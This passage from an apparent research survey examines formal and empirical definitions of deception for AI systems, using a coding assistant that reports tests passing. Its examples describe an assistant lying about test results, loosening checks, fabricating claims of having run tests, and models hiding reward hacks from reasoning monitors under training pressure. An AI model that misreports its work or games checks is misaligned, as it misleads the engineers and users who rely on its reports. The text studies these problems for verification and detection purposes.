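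Fallible records change this case as well. As before, if *h* has seen the tests fail but hasn't seen the assistant's record, she can't tell w2 from w3. The report removes w3, where the assistant disbelieves *p*, and leaves w2, so she concludes that the assistant made an honest mistake, even if it lied. Her beliefs become inconsistent only if she has also seen the record and knows that w3 is the actual state. A hearer who never considers insincerity will take every lie for a mistake as long as a mistake is possible.

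Lies can also be about what people know, and such a lie may become true. Van Ditmarsch uses a riddle in which Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3. Each knows only their own number and that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number. Bill then lies by saying that he knows hers. Anne reasons that if Bill had 1, he would now know her number, because her statement ruled out 0, but if he had 3, he wouldn't. She wrongly concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. She could have made this mistake only if she had 2, so Bill now does know her number. Any definition of lying therefore has to refer to what the speaker believed at the time of speaking.

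Some hearers expect lies, as in a betting game that van Ditmarsch and colleagues analyse. One player tosses a coin, looks at it in secret and may claim that it landed heads. The other player passes or challenges. The first player does best by claiming heads whenever the coin landed heads and in a third of the cases where it landed tails. In their logical model, the claim does not change the second player's beliefs, since she considers the opposite equally likely. They acknowledge that this is too sceptical. If she knows the strategy, a claim of heads should raise her probability for heads from 1/2 to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. Likewise, an *h* who knows how often the assistant lies can learn from its reports without believing any of them outright.

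### Agents that deceive by modelling their target

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, programmed a BDI agent that decides whether to deceive. They define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal. This definition includes failed attempts, because it omits the philosophers' condition that deception must succeed. The paper defines successful deception separately.

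Their deceiver is Donald and his target is Ivan. In terms of the coding example, Ivan asks Donald whether the tests pass, and he believes that if they do, the code is ready to deploy. Donald believes that the tests fail and the code isn't ready, but he wants Ivan to think it is. He chooses his answer in four steps:

1. He imagines giving each possible answer and adds it to his model of Ivan's beliefs.
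2. He works out what Ivan would conclude. "They fail" doesn't lead Ivan to the conclusion Donald wants, but "they pass" does.
3. He estimates his chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at judging that trust, and his confidence in his model of Ivan.
4. He lies if the estimate reaches his threshold, which is 0.75 if he is cautious and 0.25 if he is reckless. Otherwise he tells the truth.

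In the worked example, Ivan's trust is 0.4 and the other two numbers are 0.8, so the estimate is about 0.26. A cautious Donald therefore answers truthfully that the tests fail. But Ivan is sceptical, which here means he believes the *opposite* of an answer unless his trust is at least 0.75. So he concludes that the tests pass and the code is ready, which is what Donald wanted.

Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and argue that sceptics can end up helping deceivers. By their own definition it isn't deception, because Donald gave up the attempt and told the truth. A reckless Donald would have lied, and Ivan would have drawn the right conclusion. The result comes from an odd model of scepticism, in which even an Ivan whose trust is 0.7 would believe the opposite of what he hears. Van Ditmarsch's sceptic, who keeps her existing beliefs, seems a better model of a cautious person.

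The program is more useful for verification than this result. It runs in Jason, an extension of the AgentSpeak language, and stores what Donald thinks Ivan believes as an ordinary entry in Donald's belief base, such as *believes(ivan, p)*. The AgentSpeak checkers described earlier can't nest belief operators, but they can test whether the belief base contains an entry, so in principle they could check a requirement such as "Donald never says *p* when he believes ¬*p* and expects Ivan to believe *p*".

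### Deception without mental states

All these definitions need someone to specify what the speaker believes and intends, which may be impossible for a system trained by trial and error. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions that Ward had developed with other colleagues and that refer only to behaviour. These definitions apply to causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and the players' decisions affect each player's payoff.

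- An agent *believes* φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.
- It *intends to cause* an outcome if it would have been willing to switch to some alternative policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.
- S *deceives* T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S doesn't believe φ.

In their first game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its type and either defends or retreats. T sees this choice and decides whether to attack, but attacking benefits T only if S is weak. S earns 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.

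When S is weak, it deceives T by defending. T holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. So T falsely believes that S is strong. A weak S earns 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating honestly. If it were certain not to be attacked, it would retreat instead and earn 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. S also defends whatever its type, so its behaviour doesn't depend on being strong, and by the definition it doesn't believe that it is strong.

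That last step shows how much "belief" has changed its meaning. S has observed that it is weak, but it doesn't count as believing this either, because it always acts the same way. The definition therefore can't distinguish a liar from a bullshitter. It also blurs the difference between trust and reliance. If *h* doubts a report but deploys because of a deadline, she counts as believing that the tests pass, provided she would have stopped if she had seen them fail.

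In the second game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends T a number, and T tries to guess the one S saw. S usually gains when T is right, but one time in ten it gains more if T guesses the next number. Sahbane and colleagues trained S on both games in three ways. Without safeguards, S learned to deceive in both. One safeguard removed S's influence on T's decision during training. This worked in the first game, but in the second S learned nothing, because influencing T was its only way to score. The other safeguard tested each improved policy in every possible situation and rejected it if the test found deception. S then learned the best honest policy in both games.

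One of these games has two possible situations and the other has six. Each game lasts a single round, and T's policy was fixed. A coding assistant faces too many situations to test them all. The second safeguard also has to start from a policy already known to be honest.

Signalling definitions go further and drop the sender's belief and intention. They come from the study of animals, where people may call a cuckoo's egg in another bird's nest deceptive without assuming that the cuckoo has a plan. In a simple version, a sender deceives a receiver if its signal makes the receiver act as though something false were true, and the sender benefits. Some definitions of AI deception borrow this idea, but they need to specify what counts as a benefit for an AI system. The usual candidates are a higher reward in training or more approval from users.

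### Five cases compared

In each of these cases, *h* forms a false belief, deploys the code and gives the assistant a good rating:

- **Lie.** The assistant's record shows a failure, but it reports a pass so that she will deploy.
- **Half-truth.** It has loosened a check and truthfully reports a pass, so that she will believe the program works.
- **Honest error.** A filter has cut the failures out of its record, and it reports the pass that it sees.
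- **Fabricated answer.** It hasn't run the tests and has no belief about them, but it says they pass so that she will believe it.
- **By-product.** Its developer trained it on users' ratings, and confident reports earned better ones. It now sounds confident whatever its record shows, with no plan to affect what *h* believes.

| Case | Sakama and colleagues: lie? | Sakama and colleagues: deception? | Van Ditmarsch | Sarkadi and colleagues: deception? | Causal games: deception? | Signalling: deception? |
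|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | yes | yes | lie | yes | yes | yes |
| Half-truth | no | yes | truthful | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest error | no | no | truthful | no | no | yes |
| Fabricated answer | no | yes | bluff | no | yes | yes |
| By-product | no | no | depends on its belief | no | disputed | yes |

The entries for the fabricated answer depend on the proposition considered. Sarkadi and colleagues' definition excludes it because the assistant doesn't believe the tests fail. But the assistant does believe it hasn't run them. If it says "I ran the tests and they pass", both the first half and the whole sentence are lies. If it says only "the tests pass" and wants *h* to assume it ran them, it deceives her about having run them. An engineer should therefore check claims about what the assistant did separately from claims about the code.

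### Can a system deceive as a by-product?

The assistant in the last row misleads *h* as reliably as a liar would. Definitions based on intention treat this as a side effect, like the pain of a filling, which the agent may foresee but doesn't aim at. A developer could therefore prove that an assistant never lies or deceives, by Sakama and colleagues' formulas, even though its reports regularly lead people to deploy broken code. The proof would be easiest for systems to which nobody can confidently attribute intentions. This is a serious objection to using these definitions on their own as safety requirements. Some philosophers would still call the side effect deception. Heidenreich notes that Jonathan Adler thinks deception needn't be intentional, although most authors disagree.

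The objection to definitions based on effects is that they group very different cases together. The signalling definition counts the honest error as deception, since *h* acts on a false belief and the assistant gets a good rating. It could even count the cautious Donald, who got the result he wanted by telling the truth to a man determined to believe the opposite. An assistant could avoid deception under such a definition only by never making a mistake that benefits it and never talking to anyone who might misunderstand. Calling a source deceptive would also no longer serve as a warning to distrust it on other topics, since a broken filter doesn't justify that distrust.

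A causal condition can separate the by-product from the honest error without referring to mental states. The modeller can require that the benefit explains the signal, meaning that the assistant makes misleading reports because such reports earned approval. The honest error then no longer counts as deception, because the filter would have removed the failures whatever users thought of the reports. The condition still covers the confident tone, which would have disappeared if ratings hadn't rewarded it.

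The definition of intention in causal games comes close to this, and the disputed entry in the table depends on how one applies it. Suppose *h*'s approval were guaranteed. An assistant that is no longer learning would produce the same reports as before, so by this test it doesn't intend to win her approval. But if its developer retrained it with approval guaranteed, the training would no longer favour misleading reports over honest ones. If adapting through training counts as the system's own response, it does intend to influence her. Sahbane and colleagues treat agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This favours the second answer, but it attributes to the assistant an intention that may exist only in the training process that produced it.

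A developer could investigate this by training two copies of the assistant, one on ratings users give as soon as they read a report and the other on ratings they give after seeing how the code performs. If 12% of the first copy's reports and 4% of the second's are misleading, the timing of the ratings probably explains much of the difference. The comparison isn't perfect, because training also rewards the second copy more for avoiding honest errors, for instance by checking its filters.

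An engineer who only wants to protect *h* doesn't have to define deception. A requirement that *h* rely on a report only when the program is likely enough to work covers all five cases. But to fix a violation, the engineer has to know which case it is. A broken filter needs repair, while a confident tone that ratings have rewarded will probably return after the next round of training unless the developer changes what the ratings measure.

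## Do belief and intention operators apply to language models?

When a BDI program reports that the tests pass (*p*), a tool such as AJPF can check its honesty by looking for *p* in the program's belief base. A coding assistant built on a language model has no equivalent of a belief base. It is a neural network that uses billions of fixed weights to turn a sequence of tokens (pieces of text) into intermediate values, called activations, and then into a score for each possible next token. An engineer with access to the model can read all these numbers, but researchers have no agreed rule for deriving B_a p or I_a p from them. A model checker can therefore evaluate □(Say_ah p → B_a p) only on a hand-written model of the assistant, and the result depends on what that model's author assumed about the assistant's beliefs.

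### The whole network as a local state

Interpreted systems seem to allow a knowledge operator to be applied to language models, because they define knowledge for anything that has a local state. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that if the weights are fixed, the tokens processed so far determine a standard language model's computational state. A modeller could therefore use the weights and the token history as the assistant's local state. The assistant would then know *p* at a given point if *p* is true at every point with the same weights and token history.

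This credits the assistant with far too much knowledge. Suppose its context contains a reliable test log of 10,000 lines, with one failure, on line 8,000. The tests fail at every point with that log in the history, so the assistant counts as knowing ¬*p*, even if the line has no effect on anything it writes. If it then reports a pass, it counts as saying something it knows to be false, which makes an oversight indistinguishable from a lie. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, applied to everything in the context and the weights.

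The definition also covers only knowledge. To describe an honest mistake, the modeller needs a separate belief relation, and in the earlier examples we stipulated that the assistant trusts its record. It is an open question whether a language model trusts its record. Using only part of the network as the local state, such as the activations in one layer, doesn't help unless someone can explain why the beliefs are in that part.

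The definition is still useful for proving that a model does *not* know something. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". By then every run had the same tokens, and therefore the same local state, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

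### Four ways to read off a belief

Suppose the assistant reports that the tests pass, although its log contains a failure. An engineer could use any of four rules to decide what the assistant believes, and the rules may give different answers.

| Rule | Evidence in this case | Does the assistant believe *p*? |
|---|---|---|
| What it says | It repeats that the tests pass when *h* asks again | yes |
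| What it acts on | It starts rewriting the function that failed | no |
| What a probe detects | A classifier that reads its activations gives "the tests fail" a probability of 0.8 | no |
| What its written reasoning states | Its notes read "all green, write the summary" | yes |

The report is sincere by two of these rules and insincere by the other two.

The simplest rule for finding out what a model believes is to ask it, and this rule is often a good one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider this often sufficient if the answers stay consistent across rephrasings. But an assistant keeping up a lie will also answer consistently. If its answers defined its beliefs, it could satisfy the honesty requirement just by never contradicting itself.

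Asking a model a question also adds tokens, which changes the state the engineer wanted to examine. When Shkolnikov's models had no secret choice to report, their answers to repeated questions drifted. Another research team had interpreted this drift as a changing belief, but it almost disappeared when the prompt stated the secret choice.

A single answer can also mislead because models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its score. Shkolnikov asked the models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, and this happened even when the model had given the truthful answer a higher score. The scores are therefore better evidence than the text, although they still show only what the model is disposed to say.

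Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. An observer who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. A dog's owner knows roughly what the dog wants, and so can infer from its behaviour whether it believes there is food on the table. Nobody knows with similar confidence what a language model wants, if it wants anything. An assistant that rewrites a function may believe that the tests fail and want to fix them, or it may believe that they pass and want to tidy the code. When a model only converses, there are no actions to compare with its words.

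This rule works best for claims about actions that leave a record. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play short two-player games. In the standard version, the model chose A or B and sent a message to the other player, who then chose. The model was not instructed to deceive. All 18 models misrepresented their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them. Models that reasoned better also tended to misrepresent their choice more often. Because the choices were on record, Taylor and Bergen could identify these misrepresentations without a theory of what the models believed. An engineer can likewise check the claim "I did not change the tests" against the edit history, but there is no such record for checking the claim "the program works".

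A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling a pattern in the activations a belief. The pattern should be accurate, be coherent (for example, the probabilities of *p* and ¬*p* should add up to 1), work uniformly across subjects, and be used by the model. Accuracy or coherence alone is too weak a test, since many patterns in a large network may pass it. A pattern that tracks what most people would say about a statement could pass both tests on easy questions.

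A recurring behaviour may also have no single internal cause. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays "discovered attacks", in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program needn't represent this idea, because its search may find each move separately. A model's lies might similarly have no common cause that a probe could detect.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the closest thing they have to a readable belief base. But researchers dispute whether it reflects the computation behind the answer, as *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) notes. The paper cites experiments in which a hint often changed a model's answer, but the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20–30% of cases.

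Training can make this worse. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, not part of any production model, the training process could see the model's written reasoning and so put direct pressure on it. Over the run, the share of the model's "reward hacks" (shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task) that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms related to reward hacks became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of them became 26% more frequent in the solutions, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported an improvement. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the drop.

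At the end of that run, the model's written reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. An admission in written reasoning is therefore good evidence that the model took a shortcut, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

An engineer might try to avoid defining B_a by training a detector to recognize deception directly. To measure its accuracy, she needs transcripts she can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough such transcripts. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

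It is hard to tell a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door may make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, when it has only learned that whining gets it into the garden. Smith and colleagues think that a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned a similar reflex. Researchers can test for this by varying what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doubts that it needs the toilet, a reflex is the more likely explanation.

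Role-play also makes these operators difficult to apply. In one prompt from MASK, a test of model honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but described its own posture between lines of dialogue, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation. When asked what job the author of such a prompt probably had, the model very often guessed AI researcher or engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. If the model was writing fiction, it lacked the intention that the hearer believe its answer, which is the I_a B_h p in Sakama and colleagues' definition of a lie, since novelists don't expect readers to believe their characters.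 Smith and colleagues concede that asking the model about a prompt may make the fiction more obvious to it.

Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this claim, whereas "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made it drop the characters in MASK. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so obedience to instructions doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. In a possible-worlds model, the prompt would have removed the states in which it is Gemini. Its answer "I am Qwen" would then be false but sincere, although a researcher who knows that Gemini normally identifies itself correctly might label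 it a lie.

An engineer verifying a system therefore can't establish B_a p in one conversation and assume it in the next. Training a chosen belief into the model doesn't avoid the problem, because the training sometimes fails and the engineer has to use the same doubtful methods to check whether it worked.

### From a misleading output to an intention

Intention is harder to attribute than belief. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses coins to complete two sentences, one stating whether it will trade on insider information and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the completed sentences state that it will trade and hide the fact. Anyone who judged only by this output would call it deception, although the program has no intention to mislead.

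Shkolnikov's framework separates four inferences that researchers tend to run together:

- from a later report to an earlier commitment, as in the game with ten options;
- from a sampled output to a preference for that output;
- from a preference for a false answer to a preference for misleading someone;
- from deceptive behaviour to a deceptive objective that originated in the model.

To test the third inference, Shkolnikov gave the models a well-known scenario in which a trading system called Alpha acts on an insider tip and its manager, Amy, asks whether it had received non-public information. In one version Amy already knows, so a denial can't deceive her. With the financial consequences held neutral, the preference for concealment was higher when Amy didn't know than when she did, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The opportunity to mislead her therefore affected the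 answer, as we would expect if the model intended her to believe something false.

However, the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. The wording of Amy's question would make little difference to a person determined to keep her uninformed, so attributing such an intention to these models would predict steadier behaviour than they showed.

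On the last inference, Shkolnikov compared giving the models only a motive for concealment with giving them the tactic as well. Adding the tactic raised concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so giving the motive alone wasn't equivalent to giving a script. Models that concealed without a script might still have learned to do so from their training data. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive objective originating in a model.

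That seems right, but the logics don't require it. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention doesn't depend on where a goal came from, and an employee who adopts her company's goals still intends to achieve them. An assistant that learned from its training data to conceal failures also needs the same safeguards as one that worked out the tactic itself.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have a broader concern about words such as "intends". They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into them. They recommend avoiding mentalistic language that the findings don't support. For example, a model that can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use doesn't necessarily know when it is being tested itself. They also compare models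 to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about what he wants or how he behaves offstage. They don't claim that models can't scheme, and they accept that it may be reasonable to define mental states by their role in behaviour.

Their warning matters even more for formal operators, because each operator comes with axioms. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, an engineer who writes I_a p claims that the assistant will keep its goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. She can test this claim under several wordings and in several roles by blocking the assistant's first route to the goal and observing whether it looks for another. If it usually gives up, I_a p is the wrong description, even if its transcripts seem to show scheming.

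### Measuring the listener's beliefs

Some requirements avoid the problem because they don't mention the assistant's beliefs or intentions. If *c* means that the program works, the formula □¬(rely ∧ B_h c ∧ ¬c) requires that *h* never rely on the program while wrongly believing that it works. Its only belief operator applies to *h*, who can answer questions about what she believes and has little reason to lie to the engineer.

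Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turn this idea into a number, which they call *belief misalignment*. They list the relevant facts, score each as 1 if true and 0 if false, and estimate the listener's probability for each fact before and after the conversation. The distance from the truth is the sum of the differences, and the metric is

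(distance after − distance before) / number of messages from the speaker.

Suppose the assistant has loosened a check and sends *h* two messages, both true, about the tests passing.

| Fact | Truth | *h*'s belief before | *h*'s belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Nobody loosened a check | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The program works | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Distance from the truth** | | **1.5** | **1.7** |

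The result is (1.7 − 1.5)/2 = 0.1. It is positive because *h* ended up further from the truth, even though the assistant said nothing false. But the metric adds up all the facts, so more accurate beliefs about some can offset less accurate beliefs about others. If the same messages had also made her certain of some unrelated truth that she had thought 50% likely, the result would be −0.15. An engineer should therefore list only facts that matter to the decision.

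Abdulhai and colleagues tested the metric on conversations between language models, such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. Twenty people rated 60 of these conversations for deception. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for metrics that judge each statement separately. A measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed, in either direction, did nearly as well, at 0.738.

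They report deceptive behaviour in about 26% of turns without any instruction to deceive. The eight models they tested, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are now old, so little can be inferred from this figure about current systems. The training results may stay relevant for longer. In the house-viewing task, an ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama scored 0.49 on a normalized version of the metric. A version trained to minimize the metric scored 0.11, which is 77.6% lower. Its task success also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, a larger loss than their summary suggests. Simpler training on filtered conversations reduced the metric to 0.25 and left task success almost unchanged, at 0.52.

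The listener in these conversations was a language model with no reason to be suspicious, and a language model also estimated its beliefs, so the attribution problem also applies to the listener. If *h* is a real person, the engineer can ask her the questions directly, before and after she reads a report. The metric also rises when the assistant makes an honest mistake, so it measures how misleading a conversation was, regardless of intent.

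### Checking what a conversation rests on

Another approach is to check what the conversation supports instead of what the assistant believes. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime verifier that checks whether the earlier conversation still supports a model's next statement. Xiaowei Huang, who helped design PRTL*, co-wrote the paper.

A language model, the "Interpreter", first classifies each message as one or more of eight operations: observing something, proposing a hypothesis, supporting it, undermining it, revising it, resolving a question, asking one, or introducing a new concept. A conventional program then updates a map that records every claim, the claims it rests on, and its standing, which can be active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. In the coding example, the map might look like this:

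| Record | Claim | Rests on | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | The test run shows no failures | – | active |
| r2 | The fix works | r1 | active |
| r3 | The formatting is clean | – | active |
| r4 | The code is ready to deploy | r2, r3 | active |

Suppose *h* discovers that a filter had removed the failures from the output, and r1 becomes abandoned. If the assistant now writes that the code is ready to deploy, the verifier starts at r4 and follows the links to r2, r3 and r1. A statement counts as *grounded* only if every record along these links is active or resolved, so the verifier flags the assistant's statement because r1 is abandoned. The verifier can also follow the links backwards from r1 to find everything that depended on it, here r2 and r4 but not r3.

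Both searches take time proportional to the size of the map and don't call a language model. He and colleagues prove that the backward search finds exactly the claims with a recorded path to the withdrawn one. In 64 test scenarios with the correct links supplied, the backward search was right every time, while a search that looked only one step back was right in 13.

The proof covers only the recorded links, so the verifier is only as reliable as the Interpreter. In a scripted 13-turn debugging conversation, the best Interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of cases, and a small Qwen model did so in 29%. Interpretation was far more reliable on a benchmark with explicit edits, where GPT-4o recorded the removal of a relevant premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases.

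He and colleagues also used the map as a memory for answering questions and compared it with ordinary retrieval, which searches the text for relevant passages. The table shows the range of accuracy across five models on a stream of facts, 35–40% of which are later replaced.

| Type of question | Retrieval | Verifier's map |
|---|---|---|
| Needs one fact | 46–95% | 94–98% |
| Needs several linked facts | 4–13% | 64–74% |

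In long open-ended conversations, the map helped when a relevant premise had been revised (a score of 0.249 against 0.202) and made no significant difference otherwise. These tests show that the map keeps track of what is current. They are less direct evidence of how often the verifier would catch a coding assistant's unsupported statements.

A grounded statement can still be false. If the assistant lies about the test run and nobody objects, r1 stays active and every statement that depends on it counts as grounded. An engineer could reduce this risk by accepting r1 only from the testing system's own output, never from the assistant's description of it. The honesty requirement would then become □(Say_ah p → Supported(p)), which a monitor can check without determining what the assistant believes. This would catch an assistant that claims to have run tests it never ran, but would miss the half-truth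 about the loosened check, because the testing system does report a pass. To catch the half-truth, the engineer would have to ask *h* what she concluded from it.
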